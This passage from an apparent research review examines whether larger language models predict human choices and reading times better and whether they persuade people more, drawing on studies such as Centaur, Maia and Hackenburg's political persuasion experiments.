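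Training on text prediction rewards a model for spreading its probabilities over everything people might write, while the later stage of training on ratings rewards it for always giving the answer people rate highest. Suppose 60 per cent of people choose A and 40 per cent choose B. A model that predicts those percentages has an average loss of 0.67, and one that gives A a 99 per cent probability has an average loss of 1.85, even though both predict that A is more likely.

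Hu and colleagues estimated how much of the change in score came from narrower predictions. Narrowing lowered the models' scores by 1.7 points on average, while everything else about instruction training raised them by 6.5. The gain may partly reflect how the researchers questioned the models. They read the base models' probabilities directly but asked the trained models to state percentages in their replies, because trained models do much better that way.

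Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, found that base models predicted people better than their post-trained versions did in almost every comparison, across three model families and many sizes. This was true whether post-training taught the model to follow instructions, to reason or to process images. The models read transcripts of experiments and gave a probability to each thing the participant did. The transcripts came from Psych-201, an enlarged successor to Psych-101 with nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 people.

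The average differences were small, between 0.07 and 0.14 standard deviations, but they have been growing. In Alibaba's Qwen models, the gap between base and instruction-trained versions widened from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5, even as the base models got better at predicting people.

Overconfidence alone cannot explain why the post-trained models predicted people's answers less accurately. If they had only become too confident in the most likely answer, their top prediction would have matched people's answers as often as before, but it matched less often. The gap between base and post-trained models was widest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models learn people's usual mistakes from text, and that training on correct reasoning then removes them.

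Instruction training helped larger models on the benchmark of groups but hurt them on the transcripts, likely because the two tasks test prediction differently. On the transcripts, the model's own next choice is treated as its prediction of the participant's choice, so a model that has learned to reason correctly will fail to make the participant's mistake. On the benchmark, the trained model describes other people's answers in words, so it can report a common mistake without making it. If this explanation is right, a chatbot that behaves very unlike a person might still predict people well when asked to.

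### From groups to individuals

Most fears about manipulation concern a system that knows its target, so it matters whether models can use personal details. Binz and colleagues preceded the transcripts with a short interview about the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire scores. This changed the accuracy of the predictions by between −0.02 and +0.02 standard deviations, which is practically nothing. The result was the same for experiments on development from childhood, where age is known to affect behaviour. Part of the reason may be that the transcript already contains dozens of the person's choices, so details such as age add little.

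Hu and colleagues also asked the five leading models to predict the answers of particular demographic groups instead of the whole population, using questions on which the groups differed most. Every model's score fell, by between 1.3 and 4.6 points. The drop was largest for groups defined by how religious they were, at 9.9 points, and smallest for men and women, at 1.2. These results are close to a worst case because the questions were chosen to divide people, but they still suggest that a model may predict a country's answers accurately while predicting those of groups within it poorly.

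### Larger models and reading times

One line of research, on reading times, seems to contradict this. How long people spend reading a word depends partly on how much they expect it. Psychologists estimate that expectation with surprisal, a language model's loss on the word. If larger models predicted words more like readers do, their surprisal should match reading times more closely.

For a while, larger models did predict what people do more accurately. Then Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, tested 17 models from three families, with 124 million to 66 billion parameters, on the reading times of 181 people who read short stories and 10 who read newspaper editorials. They first predicted the times from simple facts such as the length of each word, then measured how much the prediction improved when they added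 each model's surprisal, a measure of how improbable the model rated each word. In every family, the smallest model improved the prediction most, and the improvement shrank with each increase in model size.

The larger models erred mainly on nouns, adjectives and names. People slow down at an unfamiliar name, but it may appear thousands of times in a large model's training text, which makes it easy for the model to predict. *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size* (2024) confirms that the reversal is strongest for rare words, which larger models predict too well. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (Zhu, Xu et al., 2026) cites work in which the reversal persisted after researchers removed the test passages from the training text, so earlier exposure to those passages doesn't explain it.

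*N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) offers a more general explanation. It found that reading times best match counts of how common a word is and how often it follows the word before it. Counts of longer sequences matched less well. Readers' eyes usually leave a word within a quarter of a second, and readers have to start planning the movement even earlier, so they have little time to use the full meaning of the passage. Language models learn these simple counts first. In a family of models trained on 300 billion tokens, the models' predictions matched reading times best after about 2 billion tokens, around when the predictions were most like the simple counts.

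The reversal looks less general in more recent tests. Zhu and colleagues trained five models on the same 30 billion tokens of Chinese and compared them on three eye-movement datasets. The numbers below show how much adding each model's surprisal improved a prediction of total reading time. They are comparable only within a row because the datasets differ in size.

| Text | 14 million parameters | 70 million | 160 million | 410 million | 1.4 billion |
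|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective novel | 1,216 | 2,219 | 2,506 | 2,610 | 2,642 |
| News reports | 365 | 488 | 508 | 396 | 396 |
| Encyclopaedia-style passages | 100 | 103 | 100 | 68 | 28 |

Predictions for the novel kept improving with model size, while those for the other texts got worse beyond a certain size. Someone with only one of these collections could therefore have been confident in a wrong conclusion about scale. In English, *Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference* (2026) reports that the second-smallest GPT-2 model consistently beats the smallest on OneStop, a recent dataset with an unusually large number of readers. This compares only two sizes, but it goes against the original finding. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) supports the original finding and extends it from reading times to brain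 scans.

The most direct challenge comes from *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues, 2025). A model's final probabilities come from its last layer, but researchers can also turn an earlier layer's activations into probabilities by skipping the layers in between. When the paper used this method, larger models matched people at least as well as smaller ones. Early layers matched quick measures such as eye movements, while later layers matched slower ones, such as the time people take to choose which of two words continues a sentence. A large model's early layers seem to produce predictions more like a hurried reader's, which its later layers then improve.

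*The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) notes, as a weakness of this analysis, that the researchers picked the best layer for each dataset and judged it on the same data. The models had between 6 and 64 layers, so the larger ones usually had more chances to match by luck. The same paper also cites evidence for the general idea, namely that the activations of early layers predict the first pass of a reader's eyes better than surprisal does.

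The reversal is therefore a weaker objection to the worry than it first appears. These experiments used the model's own surprise at each word as a stand-in for the reader's, rather than having the model predict reading times. That works only while the model is about as good at guessing words as the reader is. A chess grandmaster may be very good at forecasting a beginner's moves, even though the move the grandmaster would choose is a poor forecast. To find out whether larger models are similarly good at predicting readers, researchers could train a predictor of reading times on all of a model's activations, test it on new readers and new texts, and see whether it improved with the model's size.

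## What does training directly on records of human behaviour add?

The best chess programs beat any human player, yet they are poor at predicting the moves people make. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) compared two of them, Stockfish and Leela, with Maia, a set of networks trained on games that people had played online. Maia's design comes from AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself, but Maia was trained to predict the move the human player had made, good or bad. Each network learned from players at one level of skill. Even when the network trained on the strongest players predicted the moves of the weakest, it was right 46 per cent of the time, which matched the best result of either chess program at any level. Adding a search through possible continuations, which makes a program play better, made Maia's predictions worse.

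The original Maia used nine networks with about 92 million parameters in total. Its successor, described in *Maia-2* (2024), is a single network with 23.3 million parameters that covers every skill level and predicts people's moves more accurately. It also learned from a broader range of games. In chess, then, the choice of what to predict and which games to learn from mattered more than the number of parameters.

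### A theory or a transcript

Psychologists usually predict choices with a cognitive model, a small set of equations that expresses a theory. Suppose a person repeatedly picks one of several options, and each pick earns points. One common theory is that people keep a running estimate of what each option pays and correct it after every pick:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (points received − old estimate)

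If the old estimate of an option's payoff is 50, the option pays 70 and the learning rate is 0.3, the new estimate is 56. A second equation turns the estimates into probabilities of picking each option, using a number for how consistently the person picks the option with the highest estimate. Researchers fit this number and the learning rate to recorded choices. Each number has a meaning, but the model includes only the patterns its designer thought of. If people also tend to press the same key twice out of habit, the model's predictions will leave that out until someone adds a term for it.

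Fine-tuning a language model requires no theory of this kind. The group that later studied the effects of post-training built Centaur by fine-tuning Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on Psych-101 (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, 2025). Psych-101 contains 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. The researchers computed the loss only on the tokens in each transcript that recorded a choice, so predicting the instructions better did not reduce the loss.

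They left Llama's own parameters unchanged and trained small additions called adapters. Where a layer of the network multiplies its input X by a table of numbers W, the adapter adds a second term:

output = XW + c × XL₁L₂

L₁ reduces the input to eight numbers, L₂ expands them to the size of the output, and c scales the result. In a layer with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs, W holds 67 million numbers, while L₁ and L₂ together hold about 131,000. The adapters added 0.15 per cent to Llama's parameters, and training them took about five days on a single graphics processor. For anyone who already has a capable open model, the main constraint is getting the records of behaviour.

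### What the theories had missed

The researchers trained Centaur on data from 90 per cent of the participants and tested it on the rest. Its average loss was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama before fine-tuning and 0.56 for a collection of cognitive models designed for particular kinds of experiment. Centaur gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 64 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for Llama and 57 per cent for the cognitive models, using geometric averages. Llama therefore nearly matched the cognitive models without fine-tuning. Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one experiment, though by a modest 0.18 standard deviations on average.

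Centaur's predictions also helped explain response times, which were not part of its training. People tend to respond more slowly when several options seem plausible. Statistical models based on the uncertainty in Centaur's predictions of each choice accounted for 87 per cent of the variation in response times, compared with 77 per cent for those based on the cognitive models.

The comparison of losses favoured Centaur in one respect. Binz and colleagues gave each cognitive model a single set of parameters for everyone, so quick and slow learners were assigned the same learning rate. Centaur could adjust to each person as it read their earlier choices. Some of Centaur's advantage might disappear if the cognitive models could estimate each person's learning rate as the session went on.

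Binz and colleagues looked more closely at one experiment and found a pattern that the theories had missed. Participants chose between two products, each rated positively or negatively by four experts, some more reliable than others. The original study covered three strategies: counting the positive ratings, giving more weight to the better experts, and going by the most reliable expert who favoured one product over the other. Binz and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1, another language model, to generate explanations of the participants' choices. One was that people count positive ratings and turn to the most reliable expert only to break a tie.

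This rule fitted better than the original three, but still much worse than Centaur. Its score on the Akaike information criterion, which measures poor fit and adds a penalty for each adjustable parameter, was 181.7, against 72.5 for Centaur. The researchers then examined the choices that Centaur predicted much better than the rule did. In all of them, the participant had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because, it seemed, a more reliable expert liked it. The researchers therefore replaced the tie-break with a blend:

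score = w × weighted ratings + (1 − w) × number of positive ratings

In the weighted part, a positive rating from the most reliable expert counts for 1, and positive ratings from the next three count for 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. If the most reliable expert likes only product A, and the second and third like only product B, then B wins by 2 to 1 on the count, but A wins by 1 to 0.75 on the weighted ratings. The blend favours A if w is above 0.8 and B if it is below. With this change, the score fell to 71.7, about the same as Centaur's.

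This is some of the best evidence that training on behaviour can capture a regularity no designer specified. The regularity was also simple. Once the researchers had identified it, a formula with two adjustable numbers predicted the choices as well as Centaur, which has 70 billion parameters. The formula had an advantage this time, because the researchers fitted it separately to each participant, while Centaur had never trained on those participants. But anyone who only wants to predict people can use Centaur as it is, without having to find the formula.

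### Unfamiliar experiments

Predicting new people in a familiar experiment is easier than predicting people in a new one, so Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on experiments that were missing from Psych-101. One replaced a story about spaceships searching for treasure with a story about magic carpets but kept the same underlying game. Another, called Maggie's farm, expanded a game from two options to three. A third used logical reasoning problems based on the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), although Psych-101 contained no logical reasoning. The table gives the average loss, so lower is better.

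| Test | Centaur | Llama before fine-tuning | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

The cognitive model predicted choices poorly when a third option was added, while Centaur's predictions got no worse. With parameters taken from the two-option game, the cognitive model did only a little better than guessing, since giving all three options the same probability would have scored 1.10.

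Fine-tuning clearly improved on Llama at predicting people's answers to logical reasoning questions, but Centaur's predictions may still have been no better than chance. Its loss of 1.65 corresponds to giving people's actual answers a probability of about 19 per cent. Real LSAT questions offer five answers. If the participants also chose among five, a model that gave each answer the same probability would have scored 1.61, slightly better than Centaur.

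Binz and colleagues also used the same training on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, producing Minitaur. It predicted people well in experiments close to its training data but was less reliable than Centaur in unfamiliar ones. On six further kinds of task, including moral decisions and economic games, Centaur predicted people well throughout, while smaller models did so only sometimes. This suggests that size matters most when the situation is new. The evidence is weak because it rests largely on a comparison of two sizes. It is still directly relevant to the worry, since everyday life seldom reproduces the conditions of an experiment.

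### Does size still help after fine-tuning?

A study with more model sizes gave mixed results. The researchers who trained the 85 small models on web text had found several psychology experiments on which scale barely helped, possibly because the models needed more training on this kind of task before size could make a difference. They tested this in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026) by fine-tuning seven models on Psych-101: four versions of Qwen2.5, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and three of Llama 3, with 1 to 8 billion.

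They then compared the largest and smallest models on five experiments where scale had helped least, and on two where it had helped reliably. One of the two reliable experiments was the choice between products rated by experts. Size made a statistically significant difference on both of these, but on only one of the other five:

| Experiment | Did the largest model predict significantly better than the smallest? |
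|---|---|
| Choosing between products rated by experts | Yes |
| A game with independent, steady payouts | Yes |
| A game played by people who differed in how much they discounted later rewards | Yes |
| A game with related payouts | No |
| Learning several tasks without forgetting earlier ones | No |
| Related tasks that could need very different strategies | No |
| Choices involving risk | No |

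Ziems and colleagues suggest that, on the game about later rewards, the original models had seen too little behaviour from people like the participants, and that fine-tuning supplied it. That is plausible, but the result could also be luck. Five experiments and two model families make ten comparisons. If size made no difference to any of them, and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one result being significant at the usual threshold would still be 40 per cent. A significant result in both families would be much harder to explain as luck.

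Ziems and colleagues argue that a shortage of data can't explain why the four other experiments showed no significant gain, because the same fine-tuning was enough for size to help on the two reliable experiments. This shows that their method can detect an effect of size when the task is easy enough, but harder tasks may need more data. They used 16 million tokens, about 6 per cent of Psych-101, and their largest model was roughly a ninth the size of Centaur. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that a few billion more parameters and some behavioural data will make every kind of choice predictable.

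### Would Centaur act like a person?

Critics object partly to calling Centaur a model of cognition. In *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025), Bowers and colleagues welcome Psych-101 as a resource but make three criticisms. First, Binz and colleagues did not test Centaur severely enough to establish whether it reproduces the effects that matter to psychological theory. Second, Centaur lacks basic human limitations, so it behaves implausibly when researchers make simple changes to an experiment or give it absurd instructions. Third, even a model that passed such tests would not explain how the mind works.

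In an example of the second criticism, Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, according to a news report quoted in ArnoldIT's *the human mind in software it is alive* (2025). People usually manage about seven. Science (2025) reports that critics also pointed to superhuman reaction times.

Many of the other objections are about whether Centaur explains behaviour. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is a model of behaviour without cognition, and that the same method would probably work on any data with enough statistical regularity, even data unrelated to people. Olivia Guest, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University, told The New York Times (2025) that prediction was "a red herring" because nobody had used a theory of cognition to build the model. Binz and colleagues themselves describe turning Centaur into a unified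 theory as the next step.

Someone could influence people without a theory that explains their behaviour. Musslick (2025) compares Centaur with AlphaFold, which accurately predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they physically fold. A simulated participant could be just as useful without explaining anything, if it behaved realistically.

The criticism about behaviour under changed conditions matters more, because influencing people means changing the conditions they face. Centaur's estimate of how much of a long message a reader would remember could be badly wrong. Centaur might also have learned to predict choices without using much of the information about the task, as the title of *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* suggests. One way to check is to remove the instructions and rewards from a transcript, leaving only the choices. If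 the predictions hardly changed, Centaur would mostly be continuing each person's pattern of choices and would be little use for predicting how they would respond to something new.

Good predictions also don't guarantee realistic simulations. In most of the tests, Centaur predicted each choice from the person's actual earlier choices, so one wrong prediction did not affect the next. In a simulation, it has to continue from its own earlier choices, so small errors can add up.

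Binz and colleagues ran such simulations. In a game that required players to balance trying new options against using familiar ones, Centaur scored an average of 54.1 points and people scored 52.8. Centaur also explored uncertain options about as much as people did. In another game, people varied in how far they planned ahead, and repeated runs of Centaur produced a similar mixture. These results are encouraging because a model could match the average person without reproducing the variety among people. However, Musslick also examined Centaur's simulated behaviour and concluded that it differed systematically from people's. Success in a few familiar games therefore doesn't show that Centaur could stand in for people when someone is deciding which message to send.

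### Guessing what people conceal

Psych-101 mostly records how people learn and make decisions, and little about who they are. A manipulator might be more interested in what a particular person is hiding. A direct test of whether fine-tuning helps with this would compare how often human judges, the leading general models and a smaller model fine-tuned for the task correctly guess concealed details from the same conversations.

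If the fine-tuned model did best, training on the specific task would matter more than general ability, as it did in chess. Limiting the size of the most advanced models would then do little to prevent this kind of inference.

### Predicting movement on the road

Driving offers a way to test the effects of scale without language. A self-driving car has to predict where other road users will go and plan its own route in response. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), the self-driving company Waymo trained networks of different sizes to do both together. It found that as compute grows, the best network size grows 1.5 times as fast as the best amount of data. If growth is measured in powers of ten and compute is roughly proportional to parameters times data, as it is for language models, then ten times the compute calls for about 4 times the parameters and 2.5 times the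 data.

Researchers can test such a system in two ways. In an open-loop test, they compare its predictions with recorded journeys, which stay the same whatever the system would have done. In a closed-loop test, the system's decisions affect what happens next, so an early mistake can put the car in a situation that the recordings don't contain. Waymo found that larger scale improved closed-loop results too. This suggests that gains in prediction can carry over to action, but the network was learning to plan as well as to forecast, so better predictions of other people may not explain all of the improvement.

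Waymo made smaller networks competitive with larger ones by having them generate many possible futures and group the similar ones together. This took more compute each time a network was used, and beyond a certain point, running a larger network was more efficient.

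## Do larger language models persuade people better?

A model that predicts people well may still be unable to change their minds, so researchers have to measure persuasion directly. The two largest experiments on model size and persuasion come from overlapping teams led by Kobi Hackenburg at the University of Oxford. In one, people read a short message written by a model, and in the other they had a conversation with a model. Neither experiment measured how well the models could predict the people they were trying to persuade, so the results can show whether larger models are more persuasive, but not whether better prediction is the reason.

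### A single message

In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 24 language models argue for positions on ten US political issues, such as abolishing the electoral college. Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words on each issue, 720 in all. In April and May 2024, the team recruited 25,982 US adults and gave each of them one issue at random. Three quarters read a message from a model, 5 per cent read one written by a person, and the rest, the control group, read nothing. Everyone then rated their support for the position on a scale from 0 to 100.

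Twenty-two of the models were openly available and had between 70 million and 72 billion parameters. The team fine-tuned the base version of each on the same 10,000 examples of instructions and good responses. The developers of the other two, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, had already post-trained them and have not disclosed their sizes. The team assumed 300 billion parameters for each and found much the same results when it assumed a trillion.

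On average, the messages shifted opinion by 5.8 points. An earlier version of the paper, *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (2024), gives the relationship with size:

effect = constant + 1.26 × ln(parameters)

The natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3, so having ten times the parameters was associated with 2.9 more points, and having twice the parameters with 0.9 more. The researchers describe this as diminishing returns, because each further gain of 2.9 points would require adding ten times as many parameters as the previous one. Going from 0.7 billion parameters to 7 billion would require adding 6.3 billion, the next 2.9 points another 63 billion, and the 2.9 after that another 630 billion.

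However, a logarithmic curve never levels off: each further gain of the same size requires a model ten times larger. The team also tried curves that could bend on a logarithmic scale, but these fitted no better, so evidence for a ceiling on persuasion has to come from elsewhere.

The slope is also uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 4.3 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. It varied by issue too: larger models were only slightly more persuasive than smaller ones on affirmative action, but much more persuasive on privatising veterans' healthcare, where messages of every kind shifted opinions more.

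The published abstract describes the leading models as only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. On the fitted curve, however, a tenfold difference in size corresponds to half the average effect. The abstract's description rests partly on direct comparisons between models. For example, Claude 3 Opus was not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, although the curve implies a gap of 4.7 points. But only about 350 people read messages from Qwen1.5-7B, compared with about 2,400 for Claude 3 Opus. The team had divided readers equally among four size classes, and Qwen1.5-7B was one of 14 models in the smallest class. With so few readers, the comparison could easily miss a difference of a few points.

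### Was it only coherence?

To find out why larger models did better, the team gave every message one point each for being legible, staying on topic and arguing for the assigned side. Two of the researchers scored 200 messages by hand. GPT-4 agreed with their final scores 96 per cent of the time, so the team used it to score the whole set. This "task completion" score was the only feature that reliably predicted how persuasive a model was, while length, readability, variety of vocabulary, and moral or emotional language did not. Models that averaged 2 or less persuaded nobody, and most of the improvement in persuasiveness came between averages of 2.5 and 3.

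After the team adjusted for this score, the association between size and persuasiveness shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant. The two largest models already had perfect scores. The team concluded that making models even larger might not make their messages much more persuasive.

The adjustment removes part of the effect of size. Suppose that a small model writes a usable argument half the time, a large model writes one every time, and any usable argument moves readers by 10 points. The small model's average effect is 5 points and the large model's is 10, so switching to the large model doubles the effect because of its size. Yet if researchers compare only models that write usable arguments equally often, size will appear to make no difference. The adjusted result therefore suggests that size helped by making usable arguments more frequent, and that this source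 of improvement has run out, but it doesn't show that size was unimportant.

It is harder to tell whether larger models have another source of advantage besides task completion. A message scores 3 if it is legible, relevant and on the right side, however good its argument is, so the score can't show whether larger models also make better arguments. Size and task completion also rose together across only 24 models, which makes their effects hard to separate, and the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. The 2024 version says that task completion "appears to account for" the advantage of larger models, while the published paper more cautiously calls it "a potential mediator", meaning a possible step between size and persuasion.

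### A conversation

A model has to do more in a conversation than in a short essay, because people can object. Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments in the UK between December 2024 and May 2025, using 19 models and 707 political positions. The experiments had 42,357 different participants, or 76,977 if people are counted again each time they returned for another experiment.

Participants first rated their agreement with statements about an issue from 0 to 100 and explained their view. The model then used one of eight randomly assigned strategies, such as telling stories or presenting evidence. People could leave after two exchanges but stayed for seven on average, or about nine minutes. They then rated the same statements again, and the researchers adjusted for the initial ratings. An effect of 8 points means that average agreement ended at, say, 58 instead of 50, not that 8 per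 cent of people changed sides.

Ten of the models in the first experiment had the same post-training, which was unrelated to persuasion. Most of the effects below have a margin of error of about one point.

| Model | Training compute (operations) | Persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 7.2 × 10²¹ | 1.2 |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 2.6 × 10²² | 1.7 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 5.8 × 10²² | 3.1 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 1.7 × 10²³ | 5.4 |
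| Qwen1.5-14B | 3.4 × 10²³ | 4.9 |
| Llama3-8B | 7.2 × 10²³ | 5.2 |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 7.7 × 10²³ | 7.4 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 6.3 |
| Llama3-70B | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 8.0 |
| Llama3-405B | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 8.7 |

Among models with this shared post-training, ten times the compute was associated with 1.83 more points (95 per cent interval 1.42 to 2.25). The listeners were real people, and the models differed mainly in scale, so this is good evidence that larger models persuade better.

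The table also suggests that more parameters and more training text both help. Llama3-8B and Qwen1.5-32B used almost the same compute, but the Qwen model has four times the parameters and was 2.1 points more persuasive. Llama3-70B and Qwen1.5-72B have almost the same number of parameters, but the Llama model used nearly five times the compute, because it trained on more text, and was 1.7 points more persuasive. These are only two comparisons, though, and the two families also trained on different text.

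The gains look smaller among larger models. Each tenfold increase in compute added about 3.1 points between Qwen1.5-0.5B and Qwen1.5-7B, but about 1.4 points between Qwen1.5-7B and Llama3-405B. The researchers tested whether a flexible curve predicted the result for a model left out of the analysis better than a straight line did. The curve did somewhat better, but not by enough for them to abandon the straight line. There were too few models to settle whether the gains shrink with size.

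Using a straight line through all the models, including commercial ones, the team estimated that ten times the compute of the leading models would add 1.59 points and a hundred times would add 3.19. Those models had an average effect of 10.6 points, so even a hundredfold increase would raise it by only about 30 per cent. If the curve is flattening rather than straight, the gain would be smaller.

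### Do the two experiments agree?

The results of the message experiment seem to imply a ceiling on persuasion, while in the conversation experiment larger models continued to persuade people better. Yet the gains for each tenfold increase in parameters were not very different. In the message experiment, a tenfold increase was associated with 2.9 more points. In the conversation experiment, the gain from the smallest Qwen1.5 model to the largest averaged about 2.3 points per tenfold increase. The experiments used different countries, issues and models, so this difference means little.

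Conversations persuade people more than single messages do. Hackenburg and colleagues also had some people read a 200-word message from the same model that others talked to. The conversation moved people 2.9 points further with GPT-4o and 3.6 points further with GPT-4.5. The similar slopes don't support the team's suggestion that conversations may also benefit more from scale than messages do, though it remains possible.

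The results of the two experiments differ mainly among the more capable models. Qwen1.5-7B wrote messages about as persuasive as those of Claude 3 Opus, although the study had too few readers to compare them precisely. In conversation, its persuasive effect was 5.4 points, compared with 8.7 for Llama3-405B. This is probably because a model with 7 billion parameters can write a decent 200-word essay about a familiar issue but struggles to answer a stranger's objections for nine minutes. If so, the steep gains among the smallest models in the conversation experiment may come from learning to hold a coherent conversation, much as task completion explained most of the gains in the message experiment. The researchers didn't score the conversations for coherence, so this is a guess. They attribute much of the variation in persuasiveness to the number of factual claims a model makes.

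### Commercial models of unknown size

When Hackenburg and colleagues analysed all 17 models in their scaling study together, a tenfold increase in compute was associated with 1.59 more points of persuasion (1.07 to 2.13). Among only the models with the developers' own post-training, the figure was 0.32 (−1.18 to 1.85). That interval includes zero and barely includes 1.83, the estimate for models with shared post-training, but a direct test found a significant difference between the 0.32 and 1.83 slopes.

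| Model with its developer's post-training | Training compute (operations) | Persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-72B-chat | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 8.7 |
| Qwen1.5-110B-chat | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 7.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.6 × 10²⁴ (estimate) | 8.5 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ (estimate) | 8.6 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ (estimate) | 11.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ (estimate) | 10.5 |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ (estimate) | 9.1 |

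This comparison is too poor to show that size stops mattering in the most advanced models. One problem is that post-training also affects how persuasive a model is. The two versions of GPT-4o presumably had the same original training, yet they were about 3 points apart. Qwen1.5-72B scored 6.3 points with the researchers' post-training and 8.7 with Alibaba's. At 1.83 points for each tenfold increase in compute, the same improvement would take about 20 times the compute.

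Differences this large could hide an effect of size or create a false one. If companies put the most work into post-training their largest models, the gains from that work will look like an effect of size. Training the largest models to be even-handed about politics will instead make it look as if size doesn't help a model persuade. Nobody outside the companies can correct for this.

The compute figures are also uncertain. Most are estimates that Epoch AI, a research organisation, made from public information. For GPT-4.5, the team multiplied Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 by ten, because industry insiders had suggested that ratio. Random errors in the compute figures tend to make the relationship between compute and persuasiveness look weaker than it is. The commercial models also span a narrower range of compute than the others, which makes any real effect harder to detect.

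For anyone choosing or regulating commercial models, size is a poor guide to which model is most persuasive.

### Other comparisons between models

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 results from seven studies with 17,422 participants, each comparing a model with human persuaders. It found no significant difference between GPT-3, GPT-4 and Claude 3 models (p = 0.596). However, the interval for GPT-3 relative to GPT-4 ran from a quarter of a standard deviation worse to an eighth better, so the data are compatible with a sizeable improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

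When Hölbling and colleagues also accounted for the topic and whether people had a conversation, GPT-3 models appeared significantly *more* persuasive than GPT-4 models. They warn that this analysis may overfit, since it estimates six numbers from 12 results. It also can hardly separate the effect of the model from the effect of the format, because all the GPT-3 results came from single messages and all the Claude results came from conversations. And because each score is relative to the people the model competed against, a persuasive model could score badly if its opponents were especially persuasive.

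Experiments published in 2026 cover newer models but don't isolate the effect of size. The most useful are the two in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), which had 19,145 participants in total. Chatbots discussed either a $15 minimum wage or lower college fees for illegal immigrants. Chen, Kalla and Le measured how many more people ended up on the chatbot's side than in a control group. Hackenburg measured shifts on a 0 to 100 scale, so the numbers are not comparable.

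On immigration, the chatbots in the first experiment shifted support by 20 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a short campaign video. An earlier study had found no significant difference between an older Claude model and campaign material. Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general ability have made models substantially more persuasive. The newer models may well be more persuasive, but they also differ from the older one in training data, post-training and possibly size.

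The two experiments tested different generations from three developers. Their raw results can't be compared directly, because the chatbots argued against a higher minimum wage in the first experiment and on both sides in the second, always opposing the participant's initial view. Luckily, Grok 4 took part in both, so it can serve as a yardstick. These are the results for the minimum wage:

| Developer | First experiment, August 2025 | Second experiment, November 2025 |
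|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4: 15.9 | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 16.7 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 14.1 | Gemini 3: 13.6 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1: 11.7 | GPT-5: 14.5 |
| xAI | Grok 4: 12.7 | Grok 4: 10.7 |

Grok's result fell by 2 points with the same model, which shows how much the set-up matters. The other three developers' models all improved relative to Grok. Claude's lead grew from 3.2 points to 6.0 and Gemini's from 1.4 to 2.9, while OpenAI's model went from 1.0 behind to 3.8 ahead. These gains may reflect progress between generations, but the margins of error are wide enough for chance to explain much of them.

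The ranking of the models depended on their instructions. When Chen and colleagues told the models only to persuade, GPT-5 shifted opinion by 20.4 points across both issues and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 17.4. When they told the models to rely on information, Claude's effect rose to 20.3 points and GPT-5's fell to 11.0. The change in instructions made more difference to GPT-5's effect than the choice of developer made on average.

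Other recent comparisons are less informative about size. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), people's beliefs moved by an average of 15.7 points, in either direction, after talking to GPT-4o and by 15.8 after talking to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only 115 people talked to Gemini, so the margin of error is nearly 4 points, about twice the gain that Hackenburg's team found for ten times the compute. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared expert human persuaders with a pool of older and newer models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, so its main result doesn't show how persuasiveness differed between generations.

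### Models as listeners

Experiments on people are slow and expensive, so some researchers use simulated listeners instead. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), the listeners updated their beliefs using formulas from psychology and economics. Larger models such as GPT-5 generally did well. But Claude Sonnet 4 had little success with listeners who followed Bayes' rule and great success with some others, so its score depended on which formula the researchers assumed people follow.

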